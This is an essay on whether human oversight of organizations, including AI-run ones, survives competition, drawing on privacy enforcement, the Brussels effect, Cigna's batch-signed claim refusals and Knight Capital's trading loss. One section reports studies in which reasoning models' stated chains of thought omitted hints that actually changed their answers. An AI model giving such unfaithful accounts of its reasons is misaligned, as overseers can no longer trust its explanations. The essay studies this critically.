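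Research on web tracking suggests that detecting violations isn't enough unless someone is willing to punish them. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) loaded the same 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted each site's connections to companies that track users. Visitors from Germany and Spain, the two EU countries in the study, encountered 50.5% fewer such connections on average than visitors from elsewhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and an older privacy directive require websites to get consent before tracking people. Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea also require prior consent, but their tracking levels were much closer to those of countries that allow tracking until the user objects, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. In South Korea, 75.9%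 of the most popular local sites connected to at least one tracker, and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner.

Yu and colleagues rated only two of their ten countries, Germany and Spain, as high in enforcement. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totaling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Help Net Security's conclusion that a privacy law without active regulators has about the same effect as no law goes a little too far, because the study included no country without a privacy law. Germany and Spain also share the same EU rules, so the study can't fully separate the effect of enforcement from that of the rules.

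Still, the results fit the condition well. Anyone with a rented server can count trackers, so the low-enforcement countries can't use difficulty of detection as an excuse for inaction. Even in Europe, sites can often comply in name only. Yu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many sites kept collecting data after users had explicitly refused consent.

### When firms can move and still sell

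If a law requires every insurer that sells policies in a country to employ examiners, each one pays about $4 a claim and can pass most of it on to customers. An insurer could still gain by cheating, so the law needs enforcement, but an honest insurer doesn't lose business to exempt rivals.

Now suppose the law covers only insurers based in the country, and foreign insurers can sell there without examiners. For a foreign insurer, *qF* is zero. Domestic insurers then have a reason to move abroad and keep selling to the same customers, and the government has a reason to relax its law so that they stay. If other governments respond by relaxing theirs, standards fall everywhere, as the theory of the race to the bottom describes.

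There is less evidence for such races than people often assume. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. The survey found that the two rarely happen together. More often, politics within each jurisdiction produced a patchwork of different rules. When rules did converge, the reason was usually that governments had agreed to harmonize them or had copied each other.

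However, the legal scholar Peter Swire argued in an article on environmental law that competition between American states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. If he is right, races look rare partly because governments have already acted to prevent them. Congress cited harmful competition between states as a reason for several environmental statutes, as Frankenreiter notes in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022).

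AI-run firms might also move more easily than the firms in these studies. A factory has machines and a trained workforce, while an insurer with no employees could move by registering a company elsewhere and transferring its data. Firms would then be more likely to move, but governments might not compete very hard for them, because a firm with no employees brings no jobs. Some governments do worry about losing firms, though. Mondaq's *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* lists this fear among the reasons for Colorado's 2026 proposal to replace its AI law with a narrower one.

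States may also converge on something in between. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that American states tend to adopt mainstream rules, partly because corporations ask for them and partly because compatible rules are more useful. Ordinary rules also lower the risk of federal intervention. On this view, an unusually demanding standard of human control would have trouble spreading even if no firm threatened to leave.

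### When access to a market depends on the standard

Standards can rise if a firm has to meet them to sell in a large market. The political scientist David Vogel introduced the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995), naming it after a state whose limits on car emissions were stricter than those elsewhere. In Vogel's account, companies that already had to meet a strict rule in one place lobbied for similar rules in others. They had good reason to, since a firm already paying *c* gains if its rivals have to pay it too. Frankenreiter points out that Vogel's claim differs from the explanation writers often give, which is that carmakers built all their cars to California's standard because making two versions would have been more expensive.

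The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A shorter version of the argument, Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions under which the EU's rules become global ones:

- The EU's market is so valuable that firms would rather comply than leave.
- The EU has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It wants stricter rules than other governments do.
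- It regulates something that can't easily move. Consumers stay in Europe, while capital can leave.
- Firms find it cheaper or easier to follow one rule everywhere than to follow different rules in different markets.

When all five conditions hold, firms apply the EU's rule worldwide, even where no law requires it. They may then ask their own governments to adopt the rule, so that competitors who sell only at home must follow it too.

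Strict standards do not always spread beyond the market that adopts them. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, who sold almost none there. Financial rules are harder to export because investors can take their money elsewhere. After the United States passed strict rules on corporate responsibility in 2002, experts disagreed about whether these had raised standards worldwide or driven foreign companies off American stock exchanges. Incorporation rules are hard to export for a similar reason, because companies can choose where to incorporate.

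Some statistical evidence supports the California effect in the car industry. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns a product that is expensive to make in several versions. The effect seems not to extend to environmental rules in general. In *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined the cost of complying with pollution rules in each American state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

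The main criticism of the Brussels effect is that firms can often treat customers differently in different places at little cost. In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook announced that they would extend privacy changes made for the GDPR to users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof of the effect. Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for about two years to see whether other companies had done the same. Only a small minority of the American services adopted GDPR-compliant policies globally. Most of those that revised their policies to meet the GDPR limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans. He doubts that the cost of treating customers differently explains even the global policies, and suggests that some companies adopted them for good publicity or a reputation for privacy, which is *m* in the condition.

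His study measures what companies promised, while the tracker counts from 2026 measure what they did and point to a similar if slightly milder conclusion. About 28% of the popular sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries, which is a real Brussels effect. A roughly equal share showed them nowhere, and the rest showed them only to visitors from some countries, usually Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues therefore call EU privacy law mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans and does much less for everyone else.

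### How far each standard would spread

Control seems the least likely of the four standards to spread to countries that don't require it. An insurer can employ examiners for its German claims and none for its Brazilian ones, saving $4 on every claim it leaves unreviewed. Outcome accountability is just as easy to limit by country, because the insurer can pay compensation only where it has to. Answerability is more likely to spread. Once the insurer has built software that records its reasons for refusing German claims, switching off the records elsewhere would save very little. It might still decline to show them to Brazilian policyholders, since reasons can help people sue. An appeals system falls between these cases, because the insurer can reuse the software but pays for each appeal.

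Scholars also disagree about whether the effect reaches rules on how firms work. Product standards cover what the customer receives, such as a cleaner car, while production standards cover how the firm makes it. A requirement that people review insurance claims is a production standard. Several writers on regulation have argued that trade rarely spreads such standards, because a customer abroad gets the same goods whether or not the firm follows them. Bradford disagrees, arguing that the EU's influence covers a broad range of rules, including environmental and competition law. For human review, the sceptics have the better argument, at least as long as a firm can assign its staff separately to each market.

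The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will be a more direct test. Before then, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively predicted that parts of it would spread, especially through large American technology companies whose systems the Act treats as high-risk. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, was more doubtful because AI's risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies, the market may not be concentrated in a few giant companies, and the Act mostly sets procedures whose details are still undecided. He expected governments to learn from one another's rules instead of all adopting the EU's, though he thought it was too early to measure the Act's influence.

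Data published in 2026 looks more favourable to the Brussels effect but is easy to overinterpret. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the disclosures of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The claims differ because the Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI products in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. Citing a law in a report also costs much less than complying with it.

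The Act sets penalties of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations, but a large *F* has little effect if *q* is close to zero. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, firms can ignore those duties without risking a fine under the Act.

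### Organizations that do not seek a profit

The condition works badly for public bodies. People refused by a government benefits office can't apply to a competing one, so *m* is zero. Every wrongful refusal saves the office money, so the *s* of an appeals system may be negative. If a court fines the office, taxpayers pay, and the money may return to the treasury it came from. The condition therefore predicts that the office will drop its appeals system as soon as it can. But officials don't keep the savings, and they have other reasons to obey a law that requires appeals, such as their careers, their sense of duty, or a minister's fear of scandal. A benefits office that performs badly also rarely closes, so selection pressure on it is weak.

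Governments can also change the rules that bind them, which no insurer can do on its own. And when powerful states compete, no outside authority can reliably impose *F* on them.

A non-profit may keep a standard because it considers the standard part of its purpose. A charity hospital might insist that doctors choose every treatment even if software would be cheaper and no patient objected. Donations it receives because of this policy count towards *m*. If they don't cover the extra cost, the hospital can still keep its doctors in charge until it runs out of money. For such an organization, the condition is more useful for judging whether it needs a subsidy than for predicting what it will choose.

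Ownership can also change what counts as a loss. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so when it wrongly refuses a claim, it harms one of its owners. The other owners gain a little from each refusal, but any of them could be wrongly refused next. They may prefer to pay for examiners or appeals that an insurer with outside shareholders would cut.

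## Control: people can direct and stop what the organization does

In the insurer example, control was the only one of the four standards that cost too much to survive, because an examiner had to review every claim. But people can direct and stop an organization without reviewing each of its decisions, as shareholders and boards have long done. Whether control can survive competition therefore depends on whether people insist on reviewing every decision.

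### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons and still has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an influential definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing. They intended it to apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars as well.

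A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what the system would have done if the reasons had been different. Suppose a trading program sells a bank's shares on a day when the head of trading wants to reduce risk. It tracks her reason only if it would have kept the shares had she wanted to keep them. If it sold because of a bug, she got what she wanted by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but relied on snow in the background to do it, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

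The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. The condition can fail even when everyone means well, for example if the programmers know the system's weaknesses but assume its users are responsible for it, while the users accept the responsibility but overestimate the system.

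Having a person present is not enough to meet either condition. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't control it. An organization under human control can also still do harm. For example, a lender whose software overcharges poor customers is under human control if its owner wants the software to do this, understands how it works and knows that people will blame her.

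### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

People use "human oversight" to describe arrangements that place different burdens on an organization and fail in different ways. At a firm that trades shares by computer, for example, a trader could approve each order before it goes out, or a supervisor could watch the orders and halt the program if something looks wrong. A risk manager could also decide beforehand what the program may trade, how much it may lose, and when it has to stop for a person's decision.

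| Form of oversight | What the person does | What raises the cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect | More decisions | The person signs without looking |
| Monitoring | Watches the system and can intervene | More hours and more systems to watch | The harm happens before the person reacts |
| Goals and limits | Sets the task, its boundaries and the conditions for stopping | More kinds of decision, and more frequent changes | The harm stays within the limits |

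Case-by-case approval is the easiest for rivals to undercut, and it gets easier as AI becomes faster. Let *a* be the time the software needs for a decision and *r* the time a person needs to review it. Compared with a rival that skips the review, a firm that approves each decision takes longer by a factor of

$$\frac{a+r}{a} = 1 + \frac{r}{a}$$

Suppose the review takes six minutes. If the software needs an hour, the firm takes 1.1 times as long as its rival. If the software needs six minutes, the firm takes twice as long, and if it needs six seconds, 61 times as long. The ratio rises because the software gets faster while the review time stays the same. The same formula works for money if *a* and *r* are costs.

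A large ratio can be a small disadvantage. The insurer's reviews, for example, cost little compared with the claims it pays. The ratio matters most in fast businesses, such as share trading, and in those where the reviewed work is the product, such as software.

Monitoring is harder to undercut, because a supervisor costs the same per hour whether the system makes ten decisions in that hour or ten thousand. But monitoring only works if she notices a problem and reacts in time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that this becomes very difficult with AI agents. In its example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses most of the time the agent was meant to save. If she reads a weekly summary instead, she may learn too late that the agent sent unpublished results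 to a journalist.

Setting goals and limits takes about the same work however many decisions the system makes, so a rival gains little by skipping this work. Competition should therefore push firms away from approving individual decisions and towards setting limits. How much this shift matters depends on what the approvals were achieving.

### What human review adds

The best general evidence in 2024 was discouraging for human reviewers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone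 when the AI was better.

If this pattern holds for oversight, a reviewer helps as long as she judges better than the software. Once the software becomes the better judge, she may overrule it wrongly more often than rightly. Review would then add to the firm's losses even before counting her pay, so *s*, the losses that review saves the firm in the survival condition, would be negative.

The experiments predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, though. They also measured average performance across sets of tasks. A reviewer who makes average results slightly worse could still be worth having if she catches the one mistake that would bankrupt the firm, but an experiment with a few hundred ordinary cases would be unlikely to show this.

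More recent evidence comes from software development, where companies keep a record of every review. A programmer who wants to change a product's code submits a "pull request", and a colleague normally reads it before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes each completed. Engineers reached that target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

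Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting as before.

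The reviewers worked harder than these percentages suggest, and seem to have run out of time. If there were 3.1 times as many changes and 68% of them got a human review, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before. They also scrutinized AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion.

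The company suffered no obvious harm from this. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had been catching little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and such damage could take years to appear. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and nobody assigned the tools at random. The technology chief set a target for output and apparently none for review, and this was enough to cause the change without pressure from a rival.

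Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the study's term for contributors who apparently run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

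In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review, and newcomers' contributions went through faster than those of core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, although projects accepted them faster. So reviewers do pay attention to AI-written code in some projects, but review appears to be thinnest where one person submits a lot of it.

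AI can help with the reviewing too, but it also gives reviewers more to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they reviewed or to guide the review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. But 89% also checked whether comments written by AI were valid, so the survey does not show that AI review removes the problem of volume.

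### How supervising AI weakens the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how supervising AI wears down the abilities a supervisor needs. A person who approves one request after another stops reading them closely, and because she no longer does the work herself, she gradually loses the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that it can't handle. Adding reviewers would solve a shortage of time, but it would not keep them from losing attention and skill.

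Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the process could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, the systems will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful supervision even harder.

Their position paper reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from quite different activities, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and the training loop is a hypothesis. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorize. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fits a lack of time as well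 as it fits fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly practice without AI. If they are right, proper review means paying for more than the time spent on each case. A rival that does none of this saves money, and its reviewers' signatures look the same as those from proper review.

One of their proposals is for an organization to plant known errors among the real cases and see whether the reviewer finds them. Someone who catches 80% of errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about three times in 10,000. A regulator who could plant errors would therefore need only a few to expose a reviewer who doesn't read the files.

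### Physicians who signed in seconds

The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of a company that kept human review only as a formality. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared the tests and treatments patients had received with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

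Those refusals took doctors about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly a dozen doctors. Many states require a doctor to review a refusal made on medical grounds, and every one of these had a doctor's name on it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review can remain in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. Cigna's doctors had the authority, but they spent almost no time on each review and looked at almost no evidence. Cigna objected that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, that it covered mostly cheap, common procedures, and that nobody went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. All this may be true, but patients could still be billed. And if PXDX was only simple software, nominal compliance did not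 require advanced AI.

California responded to the use of software in such decisions with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The Act lets only a physician or another qualified health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that person has to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona passed a similar rule later that year.

The Act requires more than a signature, but it sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor who signs refusals in batches would violate the Act, but someone would have to check the insurer's logs to find out. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

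Patients sued Cigna in federal court in 2023, arguing among other things that their plans had promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. The result will matter beyond Cigna if courts start examining what a reviewer did as well as whether there was one.

### Trading limits and the Knight Capital loss

In share trading, by contrast, programs came to send orders far too quickly for anyone to approve each one. Competition then began to remove automated checks as well. Some brokers let their fastest clients send orders to the exchanges under the broker's name with no check at all, because even an automated check causes a delay.

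The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must run automated checks on orders before sending them, and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The rule's title includes the words "risk management controls", but controlling an order has been redefined from a trader deciding to place it to, in some cases, the order falling below a limit someone set months ago. This change is a loss of human control if the new arrangement no longer meets the conditions of tracking and tracing.

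According to the SEC's 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital, the firm installed new code for its order-routing system in the summer of 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a trading function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened on August 1, the missed server started running the old function. The function no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

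Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Staff were monitoring the system, but their monitoring hardly helped. Before trading began, Knight's computers sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, staff tried to find the fault while the system kept running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which spread the problem to those servers.

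The trades clearly failed the tracking condition, since they served nobody's reasons and would have continued regardless of what anyone at Knight wanted. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. The people who could have stopped the system did not understand what it was doing. Someone might have been in a position to understand it, because the old code was available to read, but Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

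Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted trades piled up, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold short. These positions had grown by almost $150 million a minute on average, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. The episode is much stronger evidence against relying on people to watch a fast system than against setting limits for it.

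Trading limits are more likely to survive competition than the doctors' reviews at Cigna. Knight bore the loss from its own failure, whereas the patient bears the loss when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year, so other trading firms had an obvious reason to connect their limits. An auditor can also test a trading limit by sending an order that exceeds it, which is easier than finding out whether a doctor was paying attention. And rule 15c3-5 covers every broker with direct access to an American exchange, so a rival can't legally save money by leaving the checks out.

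But a limit on losses only lets people stop a system. It would not have prevented Knight's program from buying the wrong shares in small quantities. People have to direct a program in some other way, such as through the strategy they give it.

### Control without a person in each decision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control an action without being there when it happens. A later paper, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, gives a further reason to look beyond single decisions. It applies the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automated driving. Baum and colleagues explain that the paper distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as the reason to brake now, from more remote ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to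 follow that plan, and a person who approved each manoeuvre might not notice.

Baum and colleagues develop this into a method for AI agents. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes down the rules, values and limits it should follow and the conditions under which it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises the instructions. Human employees learn many of their employer's less immediate reasons through training and conversation, but she has to spell these out for an agent because it can't be relied on to learn them that way. Baum and colleagues hold her responsible for the outcome even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Things can still go wrong if she writes poor instructions, the system distorts or disobeys them, or her inspection misses the problem.

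The main objection concerns the tracing condition. If nobody looks at individual decisions, eventually nobody may understand the system well enough to be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise a version of this objection themselves when they note that a commander with a legal duty to understand a weapon may still not understand it. The fading of skills that Mitchell and colleagues describe makes the problem worse, since even someone who understands the work today may not in five years. Holding a person responsible regardless of fault doesn't meet the objection. It settles who takes the blame, but the tracing condition is also meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

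How serious this is depends on how much the limits still allow the system to do. The condition requires people to understand only what the system can do and what its effects might be, not every decision it makes. A risk manager whose limits work doesn't need to know why a program sold a particular share, because she knows roughly how much it can lose before it stops. Controlling trading losses without approving each trade therefore seems possible, and it costs little.

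It is much harder when AI makes most of an organization's decisions. Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop and make a profit, and left almost everything else open. A lab could cap such an agent's spending, but nobody can write a similar limit for unfair dismissals. Whether a dismissal is unfair depends on the facts, so someone has to review each case, which brings back the burden of approval.

A common compromise is to send only some cases to a person. Liu and Xu describe a graded scheme in which AI handles routine matters alone, people supervise decisions of moderate risk, and people make the high-risk decisions themselves. This can save a lot of time. If a person spends an hour on each of the most difficult 1% of cases, the average across all cases is 36 seconds, a tenth of the time needed to spend six minutes on every case. The difficult cases also get ten times as much attention.

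Human review of selected cases depends on the system picking out the right ones, and a firm under pressure can save money by having it pick fewer. If the share of cases sent to a person drops from 1% to 0.5%, the cost of review halves. Every case that reaches a person still gets a full hour, so an outsider who doesn't know the threshold would see nothing wrong. A regulator would have to inspect the cases that no person saw to find the loss of oversight.

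## Answerability: someone must give the actual reasons

Answerability is difficult because the reasons given for a decision must be the actual ones. It still looks like an easy substitute for control, because nobody has to review a case until someone asks about it.

### Answering, steering and paying

The idea comes from philosophical work on moral responsibility. In *Responsibility as Answerability* (2015), Angela Smith argues that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgment about reasons, because others can in principle ask them to justify it. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker thinks this is only one kind of responsibility, and that someone can also be responsible in the sense that an action reveals her character, or in the sense that others may blame her for it.

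Answering for a decision takes more than reporting what happened. A passer-by can describe how a car hit a cyclist, but only the driver can explain why she thought it was safe to overtake. When software decides, the two tasks fall to different parties. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because the applicant changed jobs three times in two years. The cause of the refusal is a fact the bank can try to look up. But a person has to justify treating job changes as a good reason to refuse a loan, at least on the usual view that machines can't be responsible for anything. To answer for the refusal, the bank needs both the actual cause and a justification for acting on it. A manager who gives an excellent justification for refusing people with low incomes has not answered for this refusal if income had nothing to do with it.

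Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant apply this literature to AI in *Find the Gap* (2024). They worry that the relationship between an AI system and someone it harms is unequal in vulnerability, because the system has nothing to lose, unlike a person who has to face someone she harmed. This concerns them more than the usual worry that nobody knows or controls enough of what an AI system does to be responsible for it. They call that worry a red herring, since cognitive science suggests that people often lack such knowledge and control over their own actions too.

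People can also answer for decisions they did not steer. For example, a new head of lending can explain why loans were refused before she arrived. And an organization can pay compensation without explaining anything, as a bank does when it settles a lawsuit on confidential terms.

### Cheap to keep, cheaper to fake

Suppose the bank refuses 100,000 loans a year and 5% of those applicants ask why. If an analyst at $60 an hour needs an hour to find each reason, the bank pays $300,000 a year, or $3 per refusal. The answers don't slow the bank down because applicants ask only after the decision, and this is the main reason to expect answerability to survive competition. Answerability was also the cheapest of the four standards in the insurer example, and AI can reduce the cost further by searching the records and drafting the letters.

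Some costs don't depend on how many people ask for reasons. The bank has to keep the exact data the software used for each application, along with the version of the software that made the decision. It may also have to reject the most accurate software if nobody can recover the reasons for its decisions, while a rival that ignored this standard could use that software and would make better loans.

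The larger problem is that a language model can write a plausible explanation for a few cents without anyone looking for the true one. A bank that sends customers these explanations saves nearly all of the $300,000, and customers may find them clearer than the analyst's. The bank also avoids admitting to reasons that could lose it a lawsuit. If the penalty for giving false reasons is $5m, giving the true ones costs the bank less only if the yearly chance of being caught is above 6%.

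This can happen without anyone lying. A manager might buy the letter-writing software because it is cheaper and never ask whether the letters are true. Every applicant would still receive a reason on time, so neither the customers nor the manager could easily notice that the compliance was only nominal.

### Whether models report what influenced them

Many recent language models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. These steps appear to record the model's reasons. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

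In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

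Chua and Evans (2025) used a similar design and found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason in this way. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that the study tested only hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in the other, so neither number is a general rate of honesty.

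An older method is to tamper with the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut it short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. Later papers disagree about what this study found. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that the study found larger models generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that it found them less faithful, which is what Lanham and colleagues concluded for most of their tasks.

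*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also summarizes findings that models' reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to get the answer right, but can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. If this carries over to business decisions, explanations for difficult cases would be fairly trustworthy, but explanations for quick, routine refusals, which are far more common, would be much less so.

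These experiments used exam questions with planted hints, not loan applications, and the figures above come from early-2025 models. They show that a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer, but they don't measure how often a bank's letters would do so in 2026.

People are not very reliable at giving their actual reasons either. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. Software is easier to test in one way. A bank can have it judge the same application again with one fact changed, as often as the bank likes, which wouldn't work with a loan officer because the bank can't make the officer forget the first version.

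*Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The tester changes the factor cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and runs the model again. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model's behaviour on both versions matches what the stated reasons imply. Developers can also train models to pass this test. If such training works, true reasons would cost the bank less to provide, so it would save less by sending false ones.

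### A named person with something to lose

Penalties can also discourage false reasons, especially if they fall on a person. Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission complained of an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalize her personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. She answers to the regulator rather than to customers, and the regime doesn't require her to explain each decision.

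The regime later expanded to insurers and, in December 2019, to about 48,000 other firms, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Penalties have been rare. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* counted 64 investigations and one enforcement action. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* counted 33 open investigations and two senior managers with final notices. Weak enforcement could explain these numbers, but so could managers behaving better because they know their names are on file.

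One of the two was Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, whose case concerned a false answer. The FCA found that he had recklessly approved a letter to the regulator that contained misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. It fined him £1.8m and banned him from senior roles in finance. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1m. A bank could easily afford a fine that size, but few executives would risk a ban that could end their career to save the bank an analyst's wages.

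The government and regulators are now trying to halve the burden of the regime, partly to make Britain more competitive. The FCA announced the first changes in April 2026. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) describes larger changes proposed in October, which the FCA expects to cut yearly compliance costs of £434.5m by about 53%. Firms would no longer have to certify each year that about 139,000 less senior staff are fit for their jobs, and they could appoint some senior managers without prior approval. Senior managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps.

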